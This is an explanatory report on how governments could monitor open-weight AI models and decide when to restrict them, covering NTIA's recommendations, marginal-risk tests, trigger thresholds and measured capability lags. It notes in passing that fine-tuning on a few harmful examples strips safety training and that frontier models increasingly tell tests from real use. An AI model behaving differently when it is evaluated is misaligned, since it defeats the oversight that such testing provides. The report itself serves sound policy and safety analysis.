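# Government monitoring regimes for deciding when to restrict open-weight AI models

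## What the monitor-first approach is and where it came from

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Under the monitor-first approach, a government leaves developers free to publish weights for now and tracks evidence that would justify restricting publication later. The best-known statement of the approach is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US President from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It recommended no restriction at the time and asked the federal government to build a monitoring programme so that officials would know when restrictions were needed.

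The monitor-first approach is attractive because nobody has to decide now whether open-weight models are too dangerous to publish. But publication is close to irreversible, so a government waiting for evidence needs it before the dangerous model is released.

### Weights, and why publication is hard to undo

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what output it produces for a given input. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. People can use a closed model through a website or an API (application programming interface, a connection that lets other software use the model), but they don't get access to the weights. A developer can also choose an arrangement between closed and open, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing the model in stages so that problems have time to show up before access widens.

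According to NTIA's *Background* chapter, once a model's weights are published, anyone can alter the model with far less skill, money and computing power than it takes to train one from scratch. This helps people adapt a model to a language its developer neglected, but it also lets hostile users remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on new data) and share the result. Users can get around the safeguards of closed models too, for instance with clever prompts, but NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

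The developer also can no longer control or see what users do with the model. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take a file down, but people who already have a copy can keep sharing it. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Finally, users can run the model on their own or rented machines, which keeps a hospital's or bank's data private but also hides misuse.

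Released weights are somewhat easier to restrict when a model is large or heavily used, because it is more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can be sent legal takedown requests. Still, NTIA concluded that any restriction would work best on models whose weights are not yet widely available.

### How the report came about

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to seek public input on "dual-use foundation models for which the model weights are widely available" and then report to the President with policy and regulatory recommendations.

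The term "dual-use foundation model" has a precise meaning in the order, and NTIA took it over. It covers a model that:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (from the data itself, without human labels);
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- applies across a wide range of contexts;
- performs at a high level, or could easily do so after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

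The order's examples of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards against these uses. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

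NTIA published its questions for the public in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 21 February 2024 and accepted answers until 27 March. It asked whether anyone could estimate how long after a closed model's deployment an open model of similar performance would be deployed. It also asked whether there were ways to regain control of weights already in circulation, what they cost and how reliable they were. Other questions were which legal or security measures could reliably prevent wide availability, and whether the order's cut-off of 10^26 operations of training compute would remain a useful measure of risk. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events, and it based its findings largely on these.

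The Commerce Department presented the report, published on 30 July 2024, as an endorsement of openness. NTIA (2024) headed its press release with the agency's support for open models, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness". Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, gave equal weight to the other half of the recommendation, "more active monitoring of risks", which was the half that needed money, staff and follow-through. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded the order behind the report.

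### The three options

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter gives the case for and against three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restriction could mean a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, compulsory staged release, or agency review before publication. Supporters wanted to keep powerful models, especially those trained on biological data, away from people who would adapt them for harm, and to stop rival countries from building on American work. NTIA weighed these benefits against the loss of transparency and research, including safety research, and the chance that investment and talent would move to more permissive countries. A US restriction would also leave the risk in place if other countries able to build such models kept publishing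 theirs. Rules based on model size could miss real harms, since the models people use to generate sexual abuse imagery of children have well under 10 billion parameters. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as free speech.

Accepting or promoting openness would put the least regulatory burden on developers. It could help small businesses and academics, particularly if the government added subsidies or favourable procurement rules. NTIA objected that this approach would limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they developed and prepare for them.

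Monitoring was the middle option, and NTIA acknowledged that it would require significant investment across many agencies. Companies would have reporting duties, which burden small companies most, and might have to disclose proprietary information. NTIA also warned that if the government monitored poorly, it could spend a lot of money without reducing the risks much. But monitoring would give officials time to hire people and build infrastructure, and would let them aim any later measure at a specific risk. The public would keep the benefits of open models in the meantime.

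### Why NTIA chose monitoring

The deciding reason was uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, NTIA wrote that models were evolving too rapidly, and extrapolation was too difficult, to conclude whether open models on the whole posed more marginal risks than benefits. Its formal finding, given in its *Conclusion*, was therefore that the evidence was not sufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

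Given this uncertainty, NTIA put the burden of proof on those who favour restriction. In its *Recommendations*, it said that limits on access would substantially burden the open-weight ecosystem and so "should require significant evidence of risk". It added that a ban would cut off evidence, because researchers, regulators and civil society learn about the technology partly by working with open models. Someone who thinks publication is irreversible and the possible harm very large could argue from the same uncertainty for holding weights back until the evidence improves.

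That last argument is weaker than it looks, because research on released models mostly produces evidence about models that nobody can withdraw. NTIA conceded that, without changes in research and monitoring, evidence that would justify a restriction might arise only after the models in question had been released.

Some commenters wanted the government to prepare more but not to impose restrictions immediately. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose comment NTIA quoted, considered the risks from open, biologically capable models grave enough that the government should prepare export controls to use if they became relevant. It did not propose such controls for 2024.

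### Marginal risk

The risk that NTIA set out to weigh was marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, closed models and other tools. Public commenters generally agreed with this framing. NTIA set three conditions for a risk to count:

- It has to be greater when the weights are open than when they are closed.
- It has to be greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or for non-AI technology such as search engines.
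- It has to come from future open releases, over and above the models whose weights are already out.

The test guards against treating open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risk and benefit. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

However, once a model is public, it becomes part of the baseline for measuring risk, so a slightly more capable model adds only slight marginal risk. A series of small steps could make open models much more capable without any single release seeming to warrant restriction. A regime that relies on marginal risk therefore also needs a fixed capability threshold that applies however gradually developers reach it.

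NTIA admitted that it was hard to assess risks meeting all three conditions with the evidence it had. Tests of released models give a baseline but are little help in assessing the next model.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The programme that NTIA recommended has three steps, each with its own product.

Collecting evidence was meant to build and maintain knowledge about models, including models not yet public. The government would encourage audits and tests of closed models, and require them where it had the authority, especially for models more capable than the best open ones. It would set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights. Agencies would do their own research on biological, cyber and other risks and fund outside researchers. They would also keep a portfolio of risk cases, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses.

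Officials were meant to evaluate the evidence and judge whether the marginal risk of open models in a particular sector or use warrants government action. They would compare each indicator with its threshold and track how far open models trail closed ones. They would also need better definitions than ones based on parameter counts. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. The work would require lawyers, social scientists and foreign-policy analysts as well as engineers.

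When the government acted, it was meant to choose an intervention that fit the risk. At the severe end, it could ban all public distribution of a model, including API access. Milder options were to require developers to offer the model only as a hosted service, require a licence before release, or make hosting platforms keep restricted weights off their sites. The government could also leave the weights unrestricted and intervene downstream, for example by controlling the physical materials needed to make a weapon. NTIA reserved all these interventions for cases where a risk had crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

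NTIA wrote that the US government did not have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks from foundation models, and building that capacity was a significant part of its recommendation. It named the Export Administration Act and new legislation by Congress as possible routes to a restriction, but chose not to consider questions of legal authority in detail. The best-known plan for restricting weights later therefore does not establish that anyone in the government could lawfully do so.

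### The policymaking runway

NTIA had a partial answer to the problem of evidence arriving too late. Leading closed models had tended to reach a capability before open-weight models did, and NTIA called this gap the "policymaking runway". During that time, officials can study a dangerous capability in a model whose developer still controls access, and prepare for open-weight models to gain it.

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* puts the delay at "months or years", which is too vague to help much with planning. Commenters in 2024 disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta, the largest publisher of open weights among those NTIA cited on the point, said no general estimate was possible.

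The runway also depends on an order of events that no law guarantees. If the first developer to reach a capability publishes its weights immediately, there is no runway. If a closed model gets there first but nobody tests it for that capability, the runway goes unused.

### What the approach needs in order to work

Together, NTIA's recommendations and the gaps it left imply four conditions that must all hold for monitoring to lead to a timely restriction.

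A government that wants to stop a particular release has to know about it beforehand. Tests of closed models can show that a capability is coming, but not which developer will publish it or when.

A monitoring regime needs a decision rule, agreed in advance, that links a finding to a response. Otherwise the argument over how much evidence is enough begins only when the time to respond is already running out. NTIA's own rule is loose: the government "should consider intervening" when an indicator meets its threshold.

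Someone must have a usable power to stop publication, which a voluntary arrangement does not provide. The review of frontier models that President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary, and NOTUS reported that the order behind it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The runway must also be long enough to test the closed model, reach a decision and put an order into legal effect. If open models trail closed ones by six months and a new rule takes a year to make, an open equivalent of the model that prompted the rule will have been in circulation for six months before the rule applies.

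## Indicators and thresholds that could trigger a restriction

NTIA recommended a portfolio of risk cases, each describing one way future open-weight models could cause harm. The portfolio should include unlikely harms as well as obvious ones. Each case needs at least one leading indicator, a measurement that changes before open-weight models can cause the harm. Each indicator has its own trigger threshold, and the case lists policy responses that might reduce the risk.

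Indicators can be technical, such as AI agents' ability to act on systems outside the model, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system. If a decision depends on weighing risks against benefits, officials would also track indicators of benefit.

### NTIA's worked example

NTIA's *Appendix* fills in one risk case as a template. In this case, AI models enable more people to create a weapon, working in smaller teams, which raises the chance that a malicious person inside the country makes and uses one. The risk of scientifically sophisticated groups designing more potent weapons would need a separate case. The two indicators are how much training someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. To assess them, experts would red-team the leading open and closed models, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from them, and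 check whether a model can find methods that need only easily available materials.

Each combination of answers leads to a list of options for the responsible agency. In the table below, "models" means restricting certain classes of model, including both open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological data.

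| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Materials or tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
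| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting models is the only option in two of the sixteen cells. In both, the law already regulates the materials heavily, but a hobbyist or an average adult could still make the weapon. Officials can also move a case to a lower row of the table by tightening the rules on materials. If making the weapon takes a master's degree, moving from light to heavy regulation removes the need for any further response. If a hobbyist could make it, the same change leaves restricting models as the only option, presumably because hobbyists far outnumber people with the relevant master's degree.

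NTIA offered the template to show how a decision might work, without proposing real thresholds, and the agency could still recommend none of the options. The table also doesn't record whether the dangerous help came from a closed or an open-weight model, which is the most important fact about timing. Both cases can land in the same cell, but there is still time to keep the capability out of open weights only if the model is closed.

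### Leading indicators

NTIA's main leading indicator is the capabilities of the best closed models, which evaluators measure by red-teaming or by setting complex tasks. Open models reach similar capabilities later, and that lag is how much warning a government gets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing earlier research, puts it at 6 to 12 months. The evaluations can easily underestimate what open models will be able to do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that evaluators can assess a closed model as its developer runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, whereas open weights should be judged by the most that a well-resourced user could extract by fine-tuning. To forecast open models' capabilities, a government therefore needs to test closed models without their safeguards, which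 requires the developer's cooperation. Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Developers also declare danger levels for their own models, and a government can follow these by reading what they publish. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 companies committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to defining thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology and chemistry. When a developer declares this at a closed model's launch, a government has almost the whole lag between closed and open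 models to prepare for an open model with the same capability. Some developers have an earlier signal. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides for "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold that flags when a model might reach the danger level before the next round of tests.

Developers define the danger levels, run the tests and decide what to announce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It also found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight series without any public assessment against its own safety framework. A developer's announcement that a model is dangerous is therefore informative, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

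Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, gives the longest warning because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But its relation to danger keeps changing. NTIA expected advances in algorithms, model designs and processors to make any numerical measure outdated, and its example of two Llama models shows this for parameter counts. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. It is also unclear whether a cut-off should be raised or lowered over time. If a dangerous capability takes less compute than before, the cut-off should come down. But cheaper training also means more developers, and NTIA noted that rules covering a very large group of them could become impossible to enforce.

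China's draft export rule of 16 October 2026 has similar difficulties. It would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model passes any one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares the thresholds with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The highest training compute of any released Chinese model was about a fifth of the threshold, but four models had passed the parameter threshold. Part of the reason is that Chinese developers are short of compute and often build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for any given task. Training compute understates these models' capability. Parameter count reflects it better, but developers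 can choose to stay just below 2 trillion.

The top-ten test in China's draft export controls looks closer to a measure of capability, but the draft names no ranking body, and a model can qualify by ranking high on any one of several dimensions. These include the number of calls it receives, so the test could cover weak but popular models. The draft also does not cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before it takes effect. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the consultation would run until 15 November and that the rules were not final. China also wants the controls to protect intellectual property, so the thresholds are not purely estimates of where danger begins.

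The effort needed to remove safeguards is a useful indicator because it determines how much of a model's capability malicious users can reach. Evaluators measure it by attacking the weights themselves, for instance by fine-tuning on harmful examples, and recording how much data and computing power the attack takes. They can test a developer's unreleased model or, if the developer won't share it, the previous generation of open models. Removing safeguards currently takes very little effort. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can even prompt the model to write the examples. A surprisingly high measurement may only mean that the evaluators attacked badly. The average user's skill matters little, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and share the resulting model. Removing hazardous material from the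 training data gives more durable protection, but users can still supply the missing information when they run the model.

Officials can check who sells the physical materials an attacker would need and what the law requires of buyers. These facts change slowly and mostly in public, but they don't indicate when a capable model will arrive. They do help officials judge how much a model would matter. NTIA noted that a would-be attacker still needs expertise and laboratory equipment, and that information may not be the highest barrier. If a model finds a way around the controlled materials, the indicator is misleading, because the list of materials stays the same and can falsely reassure officials. It is also of little use for cyberattacks, which need few materials beyond a computer.

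### Lagging indicators

Reports of harm are more concrete than test scores. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers monitor external signs of risk, such as increased use of language models for cybercrime, alongside their own models' capabilities. A government could monitor these signs through reports from police forces and security companies. However, once open weights have enabled an incident, it is too late to prevent the release of that model, and the report can only help with its successors. Officials will also undercount incidents because they can't see private use and users can remove any watermark that would identify a model's output. Özcan and colleagues therefore reject the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

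An incident involving a closed model can still be a leading indicator. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of closed models through APIs to infer how people might misuse comparable open ones. If criminals are already getting useful help from a closed model despite its safeguards, officials have good evidence, before an open equivalent exists, of what it would enable.

Prosecutions provide firmer evidence than incident reports because investigators have had to establish who did what. But they come later, and a prosecutor can often prove fraud or intrusion without showing which model the defendant used. A low number of prosecutions reflects how much policing is done more than how often models are misused.

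Adoption is a relatively easy indicator to measure. Özcan and colleagues used download figures from Hugging Face, where in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. These figures miss copies shared elsewhere. The Trump administration has considered making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure would show how much businesses depend on these models, but it wouldn't reveal use by criminal groups, which need only one copy. High adoption also makes a restriction harder to impose, because more users would lose access to the next version.

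### How to assess marginal risk

None of these indicators directly measures marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right test for openness. The usual method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

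1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
3. Establish the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the addition, including with new defences that use AI.
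6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Monitoring closed models would not reliably catch attackers either, because looking for vulnerabilities is also legitimate security work. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A government relying on their conclusion now would have to check both assumptions again.

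Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexualised images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion. They found considerable marginal risk, supported by several real incidents. Photo-editing software and simpler AI tools had already caused this harm on a large scale, but users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use the result. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that governments should try to stop the spread of the general models, many of which could run on a phone or laptop. They thought it more feasible to act against models specially adapted for this purpose and against distribution of the images. A high marginal risk therefore justifies restricting weights only if the restriction would also work better than the alternatives.

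"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six steps for assessing risk and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. The gaps didn't make those studies wrong, but on their own the studies could not establish that open models had increased the risk.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline against which to measure a new model. Suppose that, in a hypothetical test, novices attempt a difficult task related to weapons. They succeed 10% of the time with web search, 30% with the best existing open model, 35% with a closed model whose safeguards work, and 50% with a closed model whose safeguards the testers have bypassed. With a new open model, they succeed 45% of the time. The new model adds 35 percentage points over web search, 15 over the best existing open model, 10 over the protected closed model, and nothing over the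 unprotected one. Each comparison is defensible, and new releases raise the baseline.

Testing conditions can also affect estimates of marginal risk. OpenAI compared its first open-weight model in years with three existing ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It fine-tuned its own model for harm but not the other three, so some of any difference would come from the fine-tuning. This errs on the side of caution, but it doesn't isolate the risk that the release adds. The Kapoor paper acknowledges that its method gives no rule for weighing marginal risk against marginal benefit and no way to cover risks that nobody has thought of.

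### False alarms and missed dangers

A low threshold will stop some harmless models, and a high one will let some dangerous models through. Standard decision theory expresses the choice as an expected loss:

L(t) = (1 − p) × a(t) × A + p × m(t) × H

Here t is the threshold and p is the probability that the next model would be dangerous if published. The false-alarm rate a(t) is the chance that a harmless model crosses the threshold, and the miss rate m(t) is the chance that a dangerous model stays below it. A is the loss from restricting a harmless model, and H is the harm from publishing a dangerous one. The formula assumes that a restriction works and leaves out the benefits lost when a government correctly stops a dangerous model.

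In a cyber case, the indicator could be the share of tasks a model solves in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The illustrative values are 5% for p, $1 billion for A and $50 billion for H.

| Threshold (tasks solved) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Loss from false alarms | Loss from misses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2% | $380 million | $50 million | $430 million |
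| 60% | 15% | 10% | $143 million | $250 million | $393 million |
| 80% | 3% | 40% | $29 million | $1,000 million | $1,029 million |

The 60% threshold is slightly better than the others. Restricting every model would have an expected cost of $950 million, and restricting none would have an expected cost of $2.5 billion, so even this imperfect test is well worth having. If H were $100 billion, the 40% threshold would be best. If a restriction could reach only half of the dangerous models because the rest came from abroad, officials should halve H when choosing the threshold, which favours a higher one.

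The same reasoning explains why a threshold for open weights should usually be lower than one for closed models. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after a mistake, which limits the harm. H. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do, and then comparing this exposure with society's ability to absorb the harm. They recommend judging all of these factors together. This is sensible for assessing a particular release but a poor basis for a trigger, since two officials could apply it to the same test results and disagree. Their support for stricter thresholds is notable because they come from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that publishes open weights itself.

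The miss rate is the least certain number in the formula. Estimating it well would require a record of dangerous open models and their earlier test scores, which governments could collect only after such models had been released. Officials can instead work backwards from a proposed threshold to the beliefs that would justify it. In the example, 60% is the best of the three thresholds only if H is between about $8 billion and $59 billion. If a serious cyberattack would cost more than that, the lower threshold is better.

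### Should a threshold bind the government?

NTIA meant its thresholds "to signal a potential change in policy", so crossing one is a reason to open a review. Other governments have not gone much further. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define thresholds for severe risks, but Tse and colleagues reported in 2026 that thresholds specific to open-weight models were still missing. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the voluntary US review of frontier models exempts American companies' open-weight models altogether.

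A binding threshold would stop officials from delaying an unpopular decision by asking for more evidence, and developers would know the rule before they spent money on training. But it would also commit the government to an indicator that may be out of date or that developers may have learned to game. China's draft is something of a compromise because a model that crosses a threshold needs a licence, but officials still decide whether to grant it.

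The best threshold depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose, in the cyber example, that crossing the threshold opened a $50 million review instead of imposing a $1 billion restriction, and that the review always reached the right answer in time. The expected loss would be $69 million with the 40% threshold and $257 million with the 60% one. A government that only wants to open a review should therefore set its threshold much lower than one that wants to restrict automatically. But if the developer can publish the model during the review, most of this advantage disappears.

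Two thresholds for each indicator would make sense. Tse and colleagues propose something similar for developers, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. Crossing the lower threshold could automatically open a government review, with publication on hold until a fixed deadline. Crossing the higher one would lead to restriction unless officials gave public reasons for an exception, such as the developer having shown that its safeguards could survive fine-tuning. The gap between the thresholds should depend on how quickly the government can act.

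## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

Estimates published in 2026 mostly put open models between about three and about eight months behind closed ones. This lag determines how much warning a government gets. Some of the spread in estimates reflects real differences between fields such as mathematics and hacking. The rest comes from how evaluators convert test scores into months.

### From scores to months

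Evaluators give many models the same tests and use the results to place them on one scale of ability. For each open model, they find the date when a closed model first reached its level. The lag is the time from that date to the open model's release.

Placing the models on one scale is the difficult part, because evaluators add harder tests as models improve and few models take every test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, uses an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model is like a student with an ability θ, and each task is like an exam question with a difficulty δ. On the points scale of CAISI's charts, the chance that a model solves a task is:

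p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

Suppose a closed model, X, solves 55 of 110 easy tasks and 10 of 110 hard ones. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on the easy tasks and 1 to 10 on the hard ones. That tenfold difference makes the hard tasks 400 points more difficult. A second closed model, Y, attempts only the hard tasks and solves 55, which puts it 400 points above X and implies that it would solve about 100 of the easy tasks. An open model solves 26 of the hard tasks. Its odds are about 1 to 3.2, so it is about 200 points below Y, halfway between X and Y. If X came out in January 2025 and Y in January 2026, a straight line between them reaches the open model's level in July 2025. If the open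 model came out in March 2026, it trails by eight months.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI fits straight lines to models that were their country's most capable at release. Other analysts, such as yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, look for the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. The choice of method can change the measured lag. For example, Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gave 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. The first closed model in the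 index to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45, and GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150. A straight line between those two models reaches 151.6 in late September, which makes the lag almost seven months.

Measuring the lag from the first closed model to pass a score can also exaggerate it. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first model to pass a threshold tends to be one that got lucky on the test. If testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck.

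### What the evaluators found

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it trailed the frontier by about eight months. It used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave the five fields equal weight. Two of the benchmarks had tasks that were not public: ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built.

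DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap also varied widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench against 78% for GPT-5.5, but both models scored at least 96% on all three mathematics benchmarks, which were too easy for them to show much of a gap even if one exists.

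In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported shorter lags for an open-weight model from another Chinese company. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It therefore trailed by about six months overall and four months in cyber, for which CAISI fitted a separate scale.

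*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures the lag in two ways. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test single skills such as reverse engineering. It also tested them on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the narrow tasks and just under seven months behind on the ranges.

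UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range mostly reflects the difference between two kinds of test rather than a margin of error. On UK AISI's best-known cyber range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the most capable closed models in cyber, so the lag on that test was more than seven months. The lag has probably narrowed overall, but the recent figure comes from only two open models.

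Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found a longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Epoch's separate cyber index.

| Evaluator | What the tests cover | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
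|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
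| Epoch AI | Overall | Average since January 2026 | Various | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| yaroslavvb | Overall (Artificial Analysis index) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. In each attempt, a model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process.

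Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model reported to have completed the attack. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did so in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

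Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI did not say when a closed model first completed the attack, so their results don't give an exact lag. But in April 2026, UK AISI had seen some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a closed model first completed the attack then, Kimi K3 followed about three months later.

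Even with exact dates, a first completion would be a noisy measure. In ten attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of none. Kimi K3 was still far less reliable than the best closed models.

Reliability may matter less to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But on a real network, failed attempts could alert defenders. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attack.

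Kimi K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI did not give the lag in months, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone.

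### Why the estimates differ

Random error in the scores probably explains little of the disagreement. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 28 points either way. If the US frontier rose from about 800 points in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to 1,260 in April 2026, 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

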